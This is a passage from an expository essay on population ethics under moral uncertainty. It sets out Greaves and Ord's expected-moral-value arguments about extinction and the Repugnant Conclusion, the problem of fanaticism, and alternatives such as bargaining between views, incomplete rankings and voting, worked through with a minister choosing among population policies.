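Another view can avoid being outweighed in the second and third scenarios only if its opposition to the total view also grows without limit. A "Reverse Total View", which values every outcome at minus its total well-being, would meet this condition, but nobody believes it. The only serious view Greaves and Ord know of that meets it is the critical-level view. Credence in several critical-level views has the same effect as credence in a single view whose level is the average of their levels, weighted by credence. The total view counts as having a level of zero, so 40 per cent credence in it and 10 per cent in a view with level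 10 have the same effect as 50 per cent credence in a view with level 2.

Giving weight to a critical-level view can reverse the total view's support for preventing extinction. Suppose future people will each have a well-being of 1, and a government has equal credence in the total view, which has a critical level of 0, and a view with a critical level of 3. The combined level is 1.5, so each future life counts as a loss of 0.5. With enough future people at stake, the government would have to favour extinction. Greaves and Ord think this unlikely in practice, because they expect future lives to be better than any reasonable combined level.

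### Are real populations large enough?

To see whether the result matters outside the limit, Greaves and Ord work through rough numbers for someone divided between the total view and a person-affecting view. They assume the two views agree about benefits to existing people.

In their extinction example, they suppose that humanity can expect to last another million years, with 7 billion people born each century. The present generation can lower the risk of imminent extinction by 1 in 100,000 if everyone gives up 0.1 per cent of their lifetime well-being. On the total view, this is equivalent to saving 700 million of the 70 trillion future lives, while the sacrifice is equivalent to losing 7 million. The net gain on the total view is 99 times the loss on the person-affecting view, so the measure has higher expected moral value if one's credence in the total view is more than about 1 per cent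 of one's credence in the person-affecting view.

In the space settlement example, present people would give up a tenth of their well-being for a century so that humanity could settle 100,000 planets for 200,000 years each. Each planet would have a tenth of Earth's population and half its quality of life. The gain on the total view would be 100 million times the loss on the person-affecting view. Even with only ten settlements lasting a thousand years each, it would be about 50 times the loss.

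The extinction estimate is less secure than the one for settlement. If humanity could expect to last another 10,000 years instead of a million, the measure would save the equivalent of 7 million future lives, exactly as many as it gives up, and would be neutral even on the total view. Greaves and Ord consider a million years conservative, since mammal species typically last one to two million years and the Earth may stay habitable for about a billion. But that evidence is mostly about natural dangers, and humanity may create larger ones itself.

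The estimates also depend on how one compares the views. Greaves and Ord find that if we instead give all theories the same spread of values, the total view outweighs the others only on some versions of this method and under more complicated conditions.

### The Repugnant Conclusion returns

Someone who rejects the total view because of the Repugnant Conclusion may still have to act as if the conclusion were true. Suppose she has 1 per cent credence in the total view and 99 per cent in the average view. She compares 10 billion people at welfare level 100 with a larger population at level 1, and she scales the two views so that they assign the same value to benefits to the 10 billion. On the total view alone, the larger population is better once it has more than 1 trillion people. When she weights both views by her credence, it needs about 99 trillion. A lower credence in the total view raises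 this threshold, but a large enough population will exceed it as long as her credence is above zero.

Greaves and Ord call this the Effective Repugnant Conclusion. If the decision-maker also has some credence in views with a positive critical level, the result instead concerns lives just above her combined level, and they call it the Effective Weak Repugnant Conclusion. They concede that this is little comfort to someone whose combined level is close to zero.

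Greaves and Ord think it is reasonable to take the result as a refutation of expected moral value, but they also offer a partial defence. On most theories that rank the smaller population higher, it is only modestly better, while on the total view a large enough population of drab lives is enormously better. Choosing the drab lives might therefore make sense as a precaution, even if they are probably worse. This explains how the rule leads to the conclusion, but anyone who finds the drab world repugnant will not consider choosing it a sensible precaution.

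The defence works better if population size has a limit. In the example, a maximum of 1 trillion lives would prevent the result, while a maximum of 10⁵⁸, Bostrom's estimate for simulated lives, would not.

### When tiny credences decide

The more general worry is that a view we give almost no credence can determine every decision if the stakes are high enough according to that view. Philosophers call this fanaticism. Their standard example is Pascal's Mugging, in which an unarmed mugger promises to use secret powers to give you an astronomical reward in return for your wallet. However unlikely his story is, he can name a reward large enough to make handing over the wallet the better bet.

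MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that the mugging is also a problem under factual uncertainty, and that whatever solves it there will probably solve it under moral uncertainty. Baker (2024), in *Expected Choiceworthiness and Fanaticism*, doubts that the known solutions carry over. One solution is to cap how valuable anything can be. But on the total view, every extra happy life adds as much value as the one before, so value has no cap, and someone who takes moral uncertainty seriously cannot rule that view out.

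She could instead limit how much weight she herself gives to very large values. Baker objects that this hides real differences. Suppose one option is better by 100,000 on a theory she gives 49 per cent credence, and the other is better by 10,000 on a theory she gives 51 per cent. The first seems clearly preferable. But if her weights level off at 100, both differences count as 100 and the second option ranks higher.

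A third solution is to disregard theories that one knows to be false. This may deal with the mugger, but nobody knows that the total view is false. The universal scale adds a further problem, because it allows any theory to have a version on which everything matters a million times more. Greaves and Ord would give such "hysterical" versions very little credence. Baker points out that evidence against them is hard to find, since they agree with the ordinary versions about every case. Even with a credence of one in a thousand, a version that multiplies everything by a million would have a thousand times the weight of an ordinary theory held with certainty.

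Greaves and Ord's best reply is that credence in the total view is not tiny. They think it should probably be at least 1 per cent, because many specialists accept the view and its rivals have serious problems. Making a small sacrifice to prevent extinction is then more like insuring a house than like handing a wallet to Pascal's mugger. Most people also think extinction would be terrible, so the rule does not override a strong moral conviction here. The reply is convincing for a 1 per cent chance that the total view is right, but less so when the chance of affecting a vast future is itself extremely small, because the expected value then depends on a tiny probability again.

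### Giving each view an equal say

Several other rules avoid fanaticism. The table shows which policy each rule selects with and without policy R as an option. Policy R is the last section's compromise, with 9 billion people at level 49. In the vote, 60 per cent of voters accept the average view and 40 per cent accept the total view. For the incomplete ranking, the minister thinks α, the weight given to population size in Budolfson and Spears's formula, could be anything from 0.3 to 0.8.

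| Rule | P or Q | P, Q or R |
|---|---|---|
| Likeliest view | P | P |
| Expected moral value, one point of average equal to one point of total | Q | Q |
| Expected moral value, agreement on benefits to 8 billion existing people | P | R |
| Expected moral value, equal ranges | P | R |
| Bargaining | A 60:40 lottery, or P | R |
| Incomplete ranking | Either | R |
| Majority vote | P | P |

If both views are scaled to the same range, the best available option on each view gets a value of 1 and the worst gets 0. On the average view, P gets 1, R gets 0.8 and Q gets 0. On the total view, Q gets 1, R gets 0.82 and P gets 0. Weighted by the minister's credences, R scores 0.81, P scores 0.6 and Q scores 0.4.

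If only P and Q are available, their scores are her credences in the two views, so the view she finds likelier always wins. This would be true even if Q also saved humanity from extinction, because Q would still score 1 on the total view. Baker thinks avoiding fanaticism doesn't justify ignoring the stakes in this way. He imagines someone equally confident in Peter Singer's view that we must give a great deal to the poor and in Dudeism, a jokey religion that advises people to take it easy. She should surely give much more of her time and money to the poor than to bowling, but the method gives both outlooks equal influence.

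The method can also let a useless option change the result. Suppose the minister learns of a policy S, with 80 billion people at level 5. Q is better than S on both views, so she has no reason to choose S. But including S widens the average view's range from 5 points to 45, which shrinks the gap between P and Q on that view from 1 to about 0.11. Q now beats P by 0.93 to 0.60. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's *A bargaining-theoretic approach to moral uncertainty* (2019) suggests measuring the range only among options that no other option beats on every view. The minister would then leave out S and choose P again.

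### Bargaining between views

Another way to reach a compromise is to imagine that each view has a representative who bargains with the others. Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant (2025), in *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, give each representative a share of the budget equal to the decision-maker's credence in that view. The representatives may spend their shares as they like or make a deal that benefits them all.

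In one of their examples, Jane is equally confident in total utilitarianism and in anti-natalism, on which creating people seriously wrongs them. She can fund fertility treatment, contraception or bed nets against malaria. Suppose that spending everything on fertility treatment is worth 10 on the first view and minus 10 on the second, that contraception is worth the reverse, and that bed nets are worth 3 on both. If each view's representative spends half the money on its favourite cause, the effects cancel out and both get 0. They do better by agreeing to spend everything on bed nets. By contrast, maximising expected moral value could mean giving all the money to fertility treatment or contraception if enough were at stake on one of the views.

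When several deals would benefit every representative, Kaczmarek and colleagues use a solution from the mathematician John Nash, which picks the deal that maximises the product of the representatives' gains over what they would get without a deal. Multiplying all of one view's values by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best deal stays the same. The views' values therefore do not need a common scale, and scaling up one view's stakes does not give it more influence.

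The minister cannot divide her decision as she could a budget, so Kaczmarek and colleagues would give the representatives lottery tickets. Without a deal, P has a 60 per cent chance of being chosen and Q has 40 per cent. On the scale from 0 to 1, this lottery is worth 0.6 on the average view and 0.4 on the total view. R is worth 0.8 and 0.82 respectively, so both representatives prefer it to the lottery, and it also gives the largest product of gains. If R is unavailable, the representatives have no deal to make, and the minister has to draw lots or, on a second version of the theory, choose the likelier winner, P. The three authors disagree about whether drawing lots is acceptable in such cases.

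Greaves and Cotton-Barratt show that the result of bargaining between moral theories can depend on whether decisions are taken separately or together. In their example, Jenny is equally confident in total utilitarianism and common-sense morality. She must decide whether to kill one person to save two, and whether to give money to homeless people or to reducing extinction risk. Total utilitarianism slightly favours killing and strongly favours reducing extinction risk. Common-sense morality strongly opposes killing and slightly favours helping the homeless. If she takes the decisions separately, the bargaining solution is to toss a coin for each. If she takes them together, each theory's representative gives way on the issue that matters less to that theory, so she kills nobody and gives the money to reducing extinction risk.

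Kaczmarek and colleagues reply that a decision-maker should consider together all the choices she can make together. That is sensible for one person with two choices but harder to apply to a government, because a cabinet could in principle trade fertility policy against climate policy, while separate departments usually cannot. Partly because of this problem, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt judged bargaining inferior to the best version of expected moral value in their draft. They no longer find bargaining clearly inferior in the later published version, which Kaczmarek and colleagues quote.

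Bargaining is also a doubtful guide when some views have much more at stake than others. If the minister gives the total view 1 per cent credence, its representative gets 1 per cent of the budget. This may be far too little to spend on preventing extinction, even if the other representatives would lose almost nothing by contributing more.

### Leaving some options unranked

The minister might decide that there is no precise fact about how to trade population size against quality of life. The Oxford Uehiro Centre's *Population Ethics and Indeterminacy* explores this idea as a way to avoid the Repugnant Conclusion. A long series of modest trade-offs, like the repeated doublings discussed earlier, can lead from an excellent population to a drab one. But if each step is only almost definitely an improvement, the small doubts may add up, so that the final population is not definitely better than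 the first.

The natural rule is to permit any option that is not clearly worse than another available option. If α can be anywhere from 0.3 to 0.8, P is better than Q for some values and worse for others, so the minister may choose either when R is not available. R is better than both for every value, so she must choose it if it is available. If she allowed every α from 0 to 1, she could choose any of the three.

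The rule can permit too much. If an enormous drab population is neither clearly better nor clearly worse than an excellent one, a government may choose the drab one. The rule can also permit a series of choices that together make things worse. Suppose a government plans P and later switches to Q, since neither is clearly worse. It then switches to a policy with 8 billion people at level 49.5, which is again permitted. This policy is clearly worse than P, which the government could have kept. To avoid this, the government has to remember the options it has turned down and refuse any new option that is clearly worse than one of them.

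Incomplete rankings are also hard to combine with credences. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord consider filling the gaps in a theory's ranking in every consistent way, and calling one option better only if it has higher expected value each time. Suppose someone has 99.99 per cent credence in utilitarianism and 0.01 per cent in a view on which one person's well-being can never be compared with another's. Saving a hundred lives then need not count as better than curing a stranger's headache, because one way of filling the gaps gives curing the headache a value of a trillion. They solve this by first giving the two theories the same spread of values, so that saving the lives counts as better. This is reasonable, but it brings back the equal influence between theories that Baker criticises.

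### Letting voters decide

A government acts for people who disagree, and it does not have credences in the way that a minister does. Greaves and Ord suggest that expected moral value could also apply to group decisions, with people's disagreement taking the place of one person's uncertainty. A democracy would more naturally hold a vote. The choice between these methods matters especially when a policy imposes risks on people who have not agreed to them. Van de Poel, in *Acceptable risk under moral uncertainty* (2025), asks whether maximising expected value across moral theories suits such decisions. He points out that governments must decide whether to seek only the greatest overall good or also weigh individual rights and liberties, and how to balance the interests of different groups.

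In the minister's case, 60 per cent of voters prefer P to R and R to Q, and the other 40 per cent prefer Q to R and R to P. P beats both alternatives, even though R is nearly as good as the best option on each view, because the vote records which option people prefer but not by how much. A legislature in which no party has a majority might do better, because its members can bargain and settle on R.

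A vote can make a decision legitimate even for people who think it is wrong, provided the decision respects limits such as the right to decide whether to have children. The other rules cannot do this. If the minister adopted R because of her own credences, a citizen who was certain of the average view could fairly ask why her credences should count for more than his.

Only people who already exist can vote. Future people count only as far as present voters care about them, so voting favours present interests, much as some person-affecting views do. This bias is serious in decisions about extinction or the size of later generations. A government could appoint representatives for future people, but it would have to decide whether they should speak for everyone who might exist or only for those who will exist whatever it decides, which is the original disagreement about population.

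Voters can be uncertain too. If every voter has the minister's credences, they will all vote for P if they follow the view they consider most likely, but they will all vote for Q if they maximise expected moral value and treat one point of average well-being as equal to one point of total well-being.
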